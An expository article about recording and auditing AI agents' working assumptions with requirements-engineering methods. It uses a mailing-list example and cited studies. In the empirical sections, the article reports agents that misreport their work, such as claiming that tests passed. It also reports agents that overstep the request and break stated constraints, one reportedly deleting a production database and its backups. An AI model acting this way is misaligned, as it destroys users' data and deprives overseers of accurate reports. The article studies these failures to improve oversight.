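# Recording and auditing an AI agent's assumptions with methods from requirements engineering

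## What is a working assumption, and how can one make a correct program wrong?

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that works out who needs a system, what should be true once it is in use, and what limits it must respect. Its practitioners interview and observe the people concerned, write down their needs, check the result with them and revise it when those needs change. Van Lamsweerde recalls in *From Worlds to Machines* that engineers had been blaming poor requirements for late, costly and disappointing software since the 1970s. A research community with its own conferences and journals formed around the subject in the 1990s.

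A working assumption is anything a developer treats as settled, without confirmation, to continue working. Developers have to make them because nobody tells them everything they need to know to build a system. Most are harmless, but some are wrong in a way that no test of the program will show, because whoever wrote the tests made the same assumption.

The developer may now be an AI agent. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a computational entity that uses a language model (a program trained on text to produce text) as its central decision-making component, to select and carry out actions toward a goal. The actions might be searching files, running commands or changing a database. People give agents tasks in ordinary language, and these requests are often underspecified, meaning they leave open choices that change the result.

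Human teams have some protection against this because they move from requirements to design to code, and each step gives somebody a chance to notice an ambiguity. Wu (2026) points out in *AssumptionMiner* that a model that turns a prompt directly into code combines these steps into one, so it resolves the ambiguity without anyone seeing it happen. Research on agents has paid little attention to this problem so far. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on how to engineer agents, of which 215 deal with testing and 26 with requirements. Most of the careful thinking about assumptions is older and concerns human developers.

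### Requirements, specifications and what connects them

Much of that thinking goes back to Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, whose framework matured in their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. The framework's central idea is that requirements concern the environment, meaning the world outside the computer, which Zave calls "the only thing" that matters about them.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains this with a lift. The passenger wants the car to come to her floor. The machine, meaning the computer with its software, cannot move the car directly. It can set the polarity of the motor, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. These events and states belong to both the machine and its surroundings, and Jackson calls them shared phenomena. The machine brings the car to the floor only because the surroundings have certain properties.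 With the motor on and the polarity set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The floor sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. When the motor stops, the car rises a further 8 inches. So if the program starts the motor and stops it when the sensor comes on, the car comes to rest a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wore and the car coasted 12 inches instead, the same program would leave a step of almost four inches at every landing, even though the code had no errors.

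The framework sorts statements accordingly:

- A requirement, R, is a condition that someone wants to hold in the world once the system is in use.
- A specification, S, is a description of what the machine itself must do, in terms of shared phenomena only, and precise enough to build from.
- Domain knowledge, K, is what holds in the environment whatever the machine does.

A system is adequately specified when S and K together entail R, which Zave and Jackson write as S, K ⊢ R. (Jackson's own paper uses E, for environment, where others use K or D.) Anyone who accepts S and K can deduce R with no further knowledge of the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that takes its definitions from the 1997 paper, gives "domain knowledge" and "domain assumption" as two names for the same kind of statement. Both names fit, because K contains both what engineers know and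 what they only suppose, but the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

The formula is useful because a failed deduction exposes a missing premise. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) gives the example of a level crossing. R is that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing. S is that the gate is lowered when an approaching train is 200 metres away. R does not follow from S until K also includes the statements that the gate comes down in 10 seconds and that trains take longer than 10 seconds to cover 200 metres, which means they travel below 72 km/h. Whoever chose 200 metres was already relying on something like these statements, and writing them down lets a railway engineer dispute them.

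### How a false premise defeats an exact program

Godfrey and colleagues also work through an aeroplane that overran a wet runway, an example they take from Jackson. The requirement was that the pilot can engage reverse thrust if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. Software has no direct access to "moving on the runway", but it does have access to pulses from sensors on the wheels. The argument therefore ran through two domain assumptions:

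- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the plane is moving on the runway.
- K1: the plane is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- K2: the sensors give pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the sensors give pulses.

K2 lets us replace "the sensors give pulses" in S with "the wheels are turning", and K1 lets us replace that with "the plane is moving on the runway", which gives R. The deduction is valid, but K1 was false on the wet runway. The wheels slid over the water without turning, so the software prevented reverse thrust, exactly as S required. Van Lamsweerde discusses the same assumption in connection with an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw, but is more careful about the cause, saying only that the incident "might have resulted" from it.

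If K is false, the deduction is still valid but no longer guarantees R. R then holds only in situations where the false premise does no harm. On a dry runway, K1 is true and the aeroplane behaves well, which is why this kind of error can persist through a long period of successful use.

Godfrey and colleagues list three ways to repair an argument of this form when it fails: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain knowledge, or weaken the requirement. Strengthening the domain knowledge is easy, because one can simply add whatever premise would complete the argument. But the repair is legitimate only if the premise is true, and someone has to check that. An agent that makes a silent guess, acting on a working assumption without ever reporting it, has added a premise in the same way and left no one able to check it.

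### Which gaps count, and what kinds there are

Not everything that a request omits deserves the name of assumption. Wu's definition, made for code that a model writes from a prompt, sets three conditions for an implicit assumption:

1. The prompt does not state it.
2. The code behaves as if it held.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but give meaningfully different code.

Wu's example is a request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. One model's seven-line answer returned the positions of the two numbers, though the prompt also allowed returning the numbers themselves. It returned an empty list when no pair existed, where other programmers would have raised an error. Both choices meet all three conditions. A variable's name does not meet the third condition, and an idea that the model considered and dropped does not meet the second.

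Wu counts an alternative as "meaningfully different" if it produces distinct observable behaviour on at least one input that the prompt does not exclude. Wu also counts the choice of a fast method over a slow one as an assumption. When both methods return the same answer, that choice meets the definition only if running time is part of observable behaviour, which is open to argument. Wu calls code "working-but-wrong" if it passes its tests but violates what the developer intended.

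The definition also applies to an agent that acts on a database or a mailbox if one replaces "the code" with "the agent's actions". However, it does not distinguish assumptions by what could show them to be wrong, a distinction that matters a great deal to anyone who has to check them.

An interpretive choice is a working assumption about what the request means. Only the requester, or someone who speaks for them, can confirm it. A domain assumption is about the world in which the system operates, and its truth doesn't depend on what the requester wants. Van Lamsweerde notes more generally that engineers can negotiate or weaken statements of what should be the case, but not of what is the case. He also singles out assumptions about how people will behave, which he calls expectations, because people may need training or instructions before these assumptions come true. A design decision settles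 how to do the work where the requester has stated no preference, such as whether to change records one at a time or in batches. It is neither true nor false, but it often brings a domain assumption with it. For example, a job that runs in batches over an hour may depend on nobody changing the data during that hour.

It is not always clear whether an error is a misread requirement or a false assumption. According to Jackson, one contributing cause of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was a panel light that indicated a valve was closed when it was open. The light showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. One can describe this as a misreading of the requirement "show that the valve is shut", or as a false assumption that the valve's position always matches the current. Jackson thinks the error arose because nobody had written down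 which observable state "shut" referred to, which made it easy to confuse the valve's position with the current.

### The mailing list

In an invented example, a marketing manager at a retail company asks an agent to "remove inactive customers from the mailing list". The agent can query and change the company's database, which includes a table of orders. It finishes in a few minutes, after making four assumptions.

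| | What the agent assumes | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | "Inactive" means no purchase in the last 12 months | Interpretive choice | The manager's answer |
| A2 | "Remove" means delete the customer's record, not suppress mailings to it | Interpretive choice | The manager's answer |
| A3 | The orders table holds every purchase | Domain assumption | A look at where the company records its sales |
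| A4 | Dates in the table are in UTC, the international reference time | Domain assumption | The database settings, or a test order |

The request alone is too vague to serve as R. A1 and A2 turn it into one:

- R: of the customers now on the list, those who have bought something in the last 12 months are still there, and the records of all the others are gone.
- S: for each customer on the list, look for a row in the orders table dated within the last 12 months, reading the dates as UTC; if there is none, delete the customer's record.
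- K: A3 and A4.

The deduction is valid. By A3, every purchase a customer has made appears as a row in the table, and every row is a purchase. By A4, the date on the row is the date the program takes it to be. The program therefore deletes a record exactly when the customer has bought nothing for 12 months, which is R.

Suppose that the company also has shops, whose tills record sales in a separate system. A customer last ordered online 14 months ago and bought a coat in a shop last week. The orders table has no recent row for her, so the program deletes her record as S requires, even though R requires keeping it. A test that compares the deletions with the orders table will pass, because the table omits shop purchases. Jackson describes a close parallel in a warehouse, where the expected stock is by definition the sum of all recorded movements, and the actual stock is what someone would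 count on the shelves. Saying that the two are equal is a claim about the world (it assumes no theft, for example), and A3 is the same sort of claim about purchases.

The manager very probably knows about the tills and did not think to mention them. Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh (2011) use their title, *Unknown knowns*, as a term for a customer's tacit knowledge of this kind.

The other assumptions cause different errors if they are false. If A4 is false and the table uses local time, the program misclassifies only customers whose last purchase fell within a few hours of the cut-off. If A1 is false because the manager meant people who had stopped opening the emails, the manager gets the wrong list even if K is true and R is satisfied, so checking S and K against R cannot reveal the error.

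In *Agentic Problem Frames*, Park (2026) applies Zave and Jackson's formula to agents. Park argues that an agent's S cannot be fixed in advance because the requests it receives are incomplete, so S has to be formed just before the agent acts, from whatever domain knowledge is available. Park supports this with two worked design cases and no experiment, but the mailing list example fits the description. Nobody had written a specification before the agent started, and within minutes the agent had settled R, written S and supplied K. A human project would usually divide these three jobs among several people.

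### What an overseer can see

The manager here is the overseer, who must judge the agent's work and correct it if necessary. The overseer normally has two records to work from. The action trace lists the steps and tool calls the agent carried out, and the self-report is the agent's own written account of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes them by who writes them. The software that runs the agent records each call as it happens, whereas the agent writes its final message to the user.

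The self-report and the trace need not contain A3. The self-report might be "I removed 1,140 inactive customers from the mailing list", which is accurate but incomplete. The trace would show a query on the orders table and a series of deletions. A reader who already knew about the tills could work out from these what had gone wrong, but other readers would not notice a problem. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, observe that a trace records what each step did, but not what it relied on. They also prove that if a record lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. More detail about the deletions would therefore not help the manager. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, add that even when every event is visible, reviewers must reconstruct which events matter for a particular conclusion.

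Nian and colleagues, who are concerned with actions, call a system auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for someone to determine whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. For an assumption, "auditable" has to mean that the overseer can find, understand, check and reverse it. To find A3, the manager must come across it without already suspecting that it is there. To understand it, she needs to see it stated in terms of customers and purchases, such as "I treated anyone without a row in the orders table as not having bought anything," and to know what depends on it. To check it, she needs to know what would show it to be false, in this case a sale recorded outside that table.

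Reversing it depends on what else the agent assumed. If the agent had taken "remove" to mean "stop the mailings", the manager could restore the woman with the coat by changing one setting. But the agent acted on A2 and deleted the record, so restoring her requires a backup, and the agent may have assumed that there was one.

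## How often do agents guess without saying so, and what does it cost?

The marketing manager never heard about the orders table because the agent acted on its assumption without reporting it. Researchers usually measure how common such silent guesses are by deleting part of a complete request and giving an agent the rest. They know what they deleted, so they can see whether the agent asks for it, states an assumption in its place or carries on as if nothing were missing. They can also score the result against the complete request to measure how much the gap hurt the requester. A low score is weaker evidence that the agent was at fault, since some missing details are impossible to guess.

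### What people leave out, and whether agents notice

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which plan a series of searches, read what they find and write a long answer with citations. To learn what people omit from their questions, they had three junior researchers spend two weeks putting questions from their own work to an agent called DR Tulu, rewriting each question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of the resulting 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question added information. The first question lacked scope (such as a period, place or population) in 45% of these 176 pairs, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer (such as criteria or format) in 33%. About a fifth lacked more than one. The participants shared only questions that had failed at the first attempt, so the figures describe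 unsuccessful requests and cannot be used to estimate how many requests are incomplete.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three existing test sets. They ran three agents on both versions, and a separate model scored every answer against a marking scheme for the complete question. Removing all three kinds lowered average scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test set. Removing only the scope or only the terminology lowered scores more than removing only the preferences. On ResearchQA, the largest set, DR Tulu averaged 0.79 on complete questions, 0.62 without the scope, 0.57 without the terminology and 0.29 without any of the three.

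One question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils removed. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking the citations doesn't help a reader spot this kind of error. For the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the share that supported the claims did not change significantly when the question was incomplete.

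The agents seldom mentioned that anything was missing. On questions with all three kinds of information removed, they behaved as follows (in per cent of runs):

| Agent | Test set | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
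| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| Tongyi-DR | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

The most common behaviour in eight of the nine rows was to show no awareness, and only GPT-5.4 asked in more than 2% of runs. A language model assigned these labels, which closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 responses. The model could use the agent's reasoning as well as its final answer, so some of the stated assumptions may never have reached the user. But some of the runs that showed no awareness did no harm. For example, when Wen and colleagues removed the words "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema,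 the answer still covered severe disease and kept full marks.

In three of four comparisons, runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than runs that showed no awareness. The two groups are not comparable, because agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, as Wen and colleagues point out, so the result does not show that stating assumptions is useless or harmful. In one case, they replaced the name of a fungus species with "a fungus". DR Tulu stated which two readings of the question it was answering, and scored 0.25 instead of 0.75. The answer was worse, but the user could see at once what to correct, and the scoring gives no credit for that.

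### Results that look finished

Programmers often judge code by whether it passes its tests, but tests cover only what somebody thought to write down. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) deleted some of the constraints from each of 49 short Python exercises. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 the shortened exercises, each with one test that a program could pass without the missing information. They hid the tests for the deleted constraints. Each model wrote five solutions to every exercise, and more than 92% of the solutions passed the visible test. On average, 54.5% of Claude's passing solutions and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's broke at least one deleted constraint, which makes them what Wu calls "working-but-wrong" code.

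On more than 90% of the exercises, either all of a model's passing solutions broke a hidden constraint or none did. One exercise asked for the unique elements of a list. The full version required them in ascending order, but no passing solution from either model returned them that way. Another exercise asked for the prime factors of a number, and every solution put them in ascending order because the usual method finds them in that order. Someone who compared five solutions to the same request could easily find that they agreed and wrongly conclude that the request had left nothing open.

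The exact percentages deserve less weight because the sample is small, neither model is current, and one person decided what each exercise was supposed to mean. Some of the deleted constraints were also ones no programmer would guess, such as reversing a string if it contains no letters.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, separated the effects of different kinds of gap. Their 48 tasks, such as setting the access permissions of a directory, require an agent to use tools. They combined five models with four harnesses, where a harness is the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its tool calls. They ran each combination three times on every version of each task, for a total of 2,880 runs per version. They checked separately whether the agent had done the intended work and whether it had respected the constraints, meaning the limits on what it may do and what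 it must preserve.

| Information given | Did the intended work | Respected the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing (which inputs or sources to use) | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, most runs did not produce the intended work, which a requester would usually notice. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as before, but every run that finished had broken a constraint. The requester then gets a result that looks right, even though the agent did something wrong to produce it. The mailing list request was missing a constraint, because the manager didn't say whether to keep the customer records.

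Two features of the design affect these numbers. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that stopped to ask counted as unfinished. The second check also applied constraints that the agents had never received, so the 4.7% reflects what happens when agents treat anything not explicitly forbidden as permitted, rather than disobedience. The tasks also included tools for doing what those constraints forbid.

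Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered. They credited each run that asked a question with the same system's average result when it had complete information. With this adjustment, the success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Even an agent trained to ask questions has little reason to ask about a restriction if nothing suggests that one exists.

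A wrong guess can do much more damage when the agent is changing live systems. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release. They let the agents act without confirmation and varied how clearly the request identified the action and its target. The agents changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, depending on the agent and model. They were barely less willing to act when the wording placed the task on a shared production system, where mistakes spread and are hard to undo. Ji and colleagues also describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. Backups may therefore not be enough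 to undo an agent's mistake, because the same mistake can delete them.

### What developers notice and object to

In those experiments, researchers created the gaps. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked instead at 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They counted an episode of misalignment wherever a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and found 16,118. A language model extracted and labelled the episodes, which took seven main forms:

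| Form | What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke a rule that the developer had stated | 38.3% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong interpretation of the request | 27.0% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misreported the state of its own work | 22.6% |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code | 17.8% |
| Wrong project diagnosis | Misread the code or the state of the system | 11.6% |
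| Overreach | Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Execution error | Ran malformed commands or tool calls | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several forms. Misread intent corresponds to a wrong interpretive choice. In 44% of those episodes, the developer had left out something that mattered. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. Wrong project diagnosis is closer to a false domain assumption. In 41% of those episodes, the agent acted before it had gathered enough information about the project. One agent, for example, blamed a cache for a build failure caused by a particular file. These percentages are rough because the model's labels for causes matched those of human experts only 72% of the time.

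Underspecified instructions account for about 15% of all episodes. The most common complaint was that the agent had ignored something the developer had said, and a log of assumptions would do little about that.

Tang and colleagues found that the developer lost only effort and trust in 90.5% of episodes. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a build. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but they cover only mistakes that developers noticed and objected to, so they leave out silent guesses that nobody noticed.

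The outcome of the problem was visible in the conversation in only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0% it corrected itself. The difference is partly due to the method, which would not count a case as an episode if the agent corrected itself before anyone complained.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per developer message fell, but inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of episodes. Typically the agent said that a feature worked or that the tests had passed, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. Because the rate of episodes fell, the growing share does not mean that developers saw more false reports. The rise is also not statistically significant within either code-editor or command-line sessions alone. Inaccurate self-reports make up 27% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20% in code-editor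 sessions. Command-line sessions came mostly late in the period, so the change in mix may explain part of the rise. Reports that are accurate but incomplete, like the one the manager received, are harder to count because the developer sees nothing to object to.

### How one mistake affects the requests that follow

Developers rarely stop after one request. *CONTRA* (2026) argues that later development may build on a misread request, so that correcting it takes more and more work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured a related effect for mistakes in code. They reconstructed 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, working on the code left from the previous requests. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never learned the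 result.

On average, ten agents completed 95% of the requests when they received them one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. An agent that succeeds on each request with probability 0.95, independently of the others, would complete 20 in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the difference does not by itself show that mistakes spread. The agents did better than 36% because Cuadron and Gupta counted a chain as complete if the final code passed every test, even if the agent had broken something along the way and repaired it later. Only 39% of chains had no such failure, which is close to the calculated 36%.

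The better evidence comes from what happened just after a mistake. Cuadron and Gupta let five models continue from code that contained an undetected error and from code that had passed its tests. The failure rate on the next request was 18 percentage points higher, on average, after an error. Part of this gap arose because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, so three of the models also attempted the same requests starting from the human developers' correct code. Claude Fable 5 failed 13.1% of them on the correct code and 21.8% on the code with the error. The failure rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.6% to 25.0% for Kimi K3. Fable 5's difference could be chance, but overall a request failed about twice as often when the starting code contained an undetected error. Who had written the code made little difference, since the agents did almost as well on their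 own earlier code, when it had passed the hidden tests, as on human code.

The agents' own checks did little to prevent this. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to agents testing what they wrote instead of what the request asked for.

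Review by another agent was no better. When models judged finished implementations, half of which were correct, they were right 53% of the time. Some models accepted nearly everything, and others rejected about half of the correct code.

A little outside information helped more. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed it one repair attempt. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had been right all along. But the repairs also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points. In a comparison of messages on two models, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed.

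### Undetected mistakes and assumption logs

The "broken assumptions" in the title are undetected mistakes in earlier code that the agent relies on, not interpretive choices. Cuadron and Gupta tried to remove interpretive choices from the experiment by having models from three different families check each specification against the hidden tests and rewriting it until all three accepted it as complete. They state that the benchmark measures correctness on fixed tests, "not user intent". A language model labeled some failures "unverified assumptions", but the results are too inconsistent to use. This cause accounts for 19% of new failures in the final labels, but in the first round it and three other causes together accounted for 4%.

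The experiment supports checking work before building on it. It is reasonable to expect that a wrong interpretive choice would also carry over into later work. If the manager next asks for the average spending of active customers, the answer will still depend on the agent's definition of "inactive" and be affected by its ignorance of the shops. But the experiment did not measure this effect.

They also don't show that an assumption log would raise completion by eight points. The message that verification had failed came from tests that already encoded the right answer, whereas a log comes from the agent, which cannot record a mistake it doesn't know it has made. The agent could record that it was relying on earlier code nobody had checked. An overseer would then know where to look, but would still have to check that code.

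A record seems more likely to help where an agent has lost track of its own earlier work. In about 44% of first failures in a chain, the agent broke something that had worked before, and in 85% of those cases it broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain. In one case, GPT-5.6 wrote some decorators (Python code that adds behaviour to a function) to satisfy request 8. Later it had to change them, but could no longer see that conversation. It searched the project's history for earlier expectations about the decorators, saw that they had only just appeared, decided that it had nothing to preserve and redesigned them. Two of request 8's tests then failed. A traceability link from the decorators to request 8 would have shown that the agent's conclusion was wrong, though Cuadron and Gupta did not test whether agents given such links would use them.

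## How do software engineers write assumptions down and link them to the work?

The simplest record of an assumption is a comment in the program, next to the code that relies on it. In *Self-Claimed Assumptions in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2021) searched the comments of nine libraries for building neural networks for "assume", "assumption" and related words. They found 3,084 stated assumptions in 1,775 files. TensorFlow had 1,460 and Keras had 8, but the size of the libraries and the phrasing of their comments may explain the difference as much as how much the developers assumed.

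Comments only help people who read the code, and many people affected by an assumption never do. For example, one TensorFlow algorithm relied on being able to copy any tensor (an array of numbers) from one device to another. Some tensors could not be copied this way, and users who did not know about the assumption ran into failures. According to Yang and colleagues, one of the resulting bug reports took more than nine months to close and involved seventeen developers and users. Also, nobody is responsible for checking comments.

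### The Assumptions Management System

The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, built a prototype that gave somebody that job. Lewis, Mahatham and Wrage (2004), in *Assumptions Management in Software Development*, describe this Assumptions Management System (AMS). They expected developers to neglect any list of assumptions kept apart from the code, because other documentation so often falls behind the code. The system therefore starts from comments:

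1. The developer writes a structured comment in the Java source code while programming. It has two fields, a type and a description in ordinary English.
2. The developer runs an extractor, a program that reads every Java file in a folder and copies the assumptions into a central database, the repository. It also stores the developer's name and the place in the code where each assumption occurs.
3. A validator marks each assumption as valid or invalid and can add an explanation. The project manager decides in advance which role validates each type of assumption, and assigns people to the roles. A validator might be an architect, a tester or an expert in the field where the software will operate.
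4. Other people on the project search the repository by type, location or text. They can also see the history of each validation.

Lewis and colleagues distinguish five types of assumption and take their examples from the code of AMS itself:

| Type | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The order in which parts of the program run | The initialization method runs before this one |
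| Environment | The machines and software the program will work with | The database management system is Oracle 9i |
| Data | What the program receives or produces | A line contains fewer than 1,000,000 characters |
| Usage | How people will use the program | The user starts it from the command line and supplies a folder and a user ID |
| Convention | The standards the developer follows | Assumptions follow a particular 2001 version of the XML Schema standard |

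They tried the system on one small project, the development of AMS. Each week they met the developers to review the assumptions in the code. At one meeting they rejected a data assumption about the repository's own keys. A developer had generated a key for each assumption by hashing its type and description (converting the text into a short code), assuming that this combination would be unique. But programmers often copy and paste code, comments included, so identical assumptions could easily appear in two places in a program and get the same key.

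Most of the assumptions the reviewers marked invalid were interpretations of requirements. Lewis and colleagues were not always free to answer questions, so the developers decided for themselves what a requirement meant. An agent that works while its requester is away is in much the same position.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the practice kept them from delivering a system that would have failed to satisfy its stakeholders. That is plausible, but the people who judged the method had also designed it. Lewis and colleagues don't report how many assumptions the developers recorded or how many they rejected, and they had no comparison project. Weekly meetings might have exposed many of the same misunderstandings without a repository.

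None of the five types in their scheme covers interpretations of requirements, although in their experience these caused most of the trouble. A developer would have to file such an assumption by its subject, such as data or usage, and the type determines who checks it. In the mailing list example, a developer could file A1 (that "inactive" means no purchase in the last 12 months) as a data assumption. It would then go to a database expert, who has no way of knowing what the manager meant. AMS lets an organisation add types, so it could add one for interpretations, with the requester as validator.

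The developers did not mind the extra work of recording assumptions, which one said was "just like writing comments," and they liked learning early whether they were on the right track. The prototype did not notify validators when new assumptions arrived. Lewis and colleagues listed email alerts as a future improvement, but their group then stopped working on the subject. By then they thought the coding stage was too late to find inconsistencies between systems that have to work together, and they expected recording to be harder at earlier stages, where organisations' methods vary more.

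### Assumptions in requirements documents

Requirements engineers can record assumptions before anyone writes code. Their documents often have a section titled "assumptions and dependencies", which lists things that the requirements rely on but the developers do not control. The customer and other stakeholders then review this section along with the requirements.

As in the level-crossing example, writing an assumption down lets someone who knows the facts dispute it. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) gives the example of software that keeps a train's doors shut while the train is moving. Engineers would check their assumptions with whoever is responsible for the speed sensor and the door mechanism. Assumptions also affect how much engineers have to build. If the designers of a meeting scheduler assume that people reply promptly when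 asked for their availability, the scheduler can simply wait for the replies.

KAOS, a method that builds requirements up from goals, shows which requirements depend on which assumptions, which a list at the front of a document doesn't. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) applies it to software that triggers a nuclear power plant's safety injection system when water pressure in the cooling system is low. Operators can block the injection while the plant is starting up or cooling down. One assumption is that operators never press the block button at any other time. Its entry has a name, a definition in words, a definition in logic and the party responsible (the operator). A diagram links the assumptions and software requirements to the higher goals they support. Engineers then negate each assumption and ask what would happen if, say, an operator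 pressed the button at the wrong time.

"Responsible" means something different here than in AMS. The operator is responsible for making the assumption true, whereas an AMS validator decides whether it is true. An entry may need to name both people. For example, A3 assumes that the orders table holds every purchase. Somebody at the company would have to make sure that shop sales reach the table, and somebody else might be better placed to notice if they don't.

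### Reasons behind decisions

Other practices record decisions, and assumptions appear only as part of the reasons for those decisions. Engineers call these reasons the design rationale. *HCI in the software process*, a textbook chapter on designing for users, describes two notations for recording it.

Horst Rittel developed the issue-based information system (IBIS) in the 1970s for use during design meetings. Participants write down an issue, the positions people take on it, and the arguments for and against each. They can then raise further issues, so the record grows into a tree that preserves the order of the discussion. In the mailing list example, the issue might be what "remove" means. One position is to delete the customer's record, and another is to keep the record but stop the mailings. An argument for the second is that the company can easily reverse it.

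Designers usually write Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC) afterwards, to set out the alternatives logically, even if nobody discussed them that way. The question would be how to take an inactive customer off the list, and the two options would be the same. The criteria might be that the customer gets no more mail, that the company can undo the change and that it keeps no personal data it doesn't need. A solid line connects an option to a criterion it meets, and a dashed line connects it to one it fails. The notation cannot show that one criterion matters more than another, so a reader may not be able to tell from the diagram why the designers chose one option over the other.

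Both notations can expose an interpretive choice, but only if someone has noticed it. The same textbook chapter describes a microwave oven whose clock used a 12-hour cycle. The testers must all have expected this, because nobody discovered until the oven was shipping that users who thought in 24-hour time could not set the time they wanted. By then the maker could only change the manual. A designer who had never thought of the 24-hour clock would not have written "12 or 24 hours?" as an issue, and an agent that never considers any meaning of "remove" except "delete" would not record that choice either.

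Software teams now often use a shorter format, the architecture decision record (ADR). As *Architecture Decision Record* explains, Michael Nygard coined the term in 2011, though the idea of a decision log was older. He proposed the format in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a blog post that is itself an ADR. Developers write one record for each decision that affects the structure of the system or how they build it. The record is a text file of one or two pages with five parts:

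- a title
- the context, meaning the circumstances that bear on the decision
- the decision itself
- its status, such as "proposed", "accepted" or "superseded"
- its consequences, including the bad ones

The team numbers the files and keeps them with the code. If it reverses a decision, it marks the old record as superseded instead of deleting it. Nygard wanted to help newcomers who find a puzzling decision and can only accept or change it blindly. The agent that redesigned the decorators in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment changed a decision blindly. When Nygard wrote the post, Cognitect had used ADRs on a few projects for about three months, and the six to ten developers who had joined those projects said they appreciated the context. Their feedback is encouraging, but it is little evidence of whether the records prevented mistakes.

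ADRs can make assumptions look like facts. Nygard says to describe facts in neutral language in the context part. An agent that followed this instruction might write "The orders table holds the company's purchases" under context and "We will delete customers with no order in the last 12 months" under decision. A3 would then look like an established fact. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) say that an older template by Tyree and Akerman explicitly includes assumptions. They add that Nygard's format became popular because teams can adopt it easily, but that it is less suited to complicated decisions.

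### Assumption nodes in safety cases

Engineers who must convince others that a system is safe keep a stricter record. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. In many industries, reviewers must accept it as part of the safety process, and engineers maintain it throughout the product's life.

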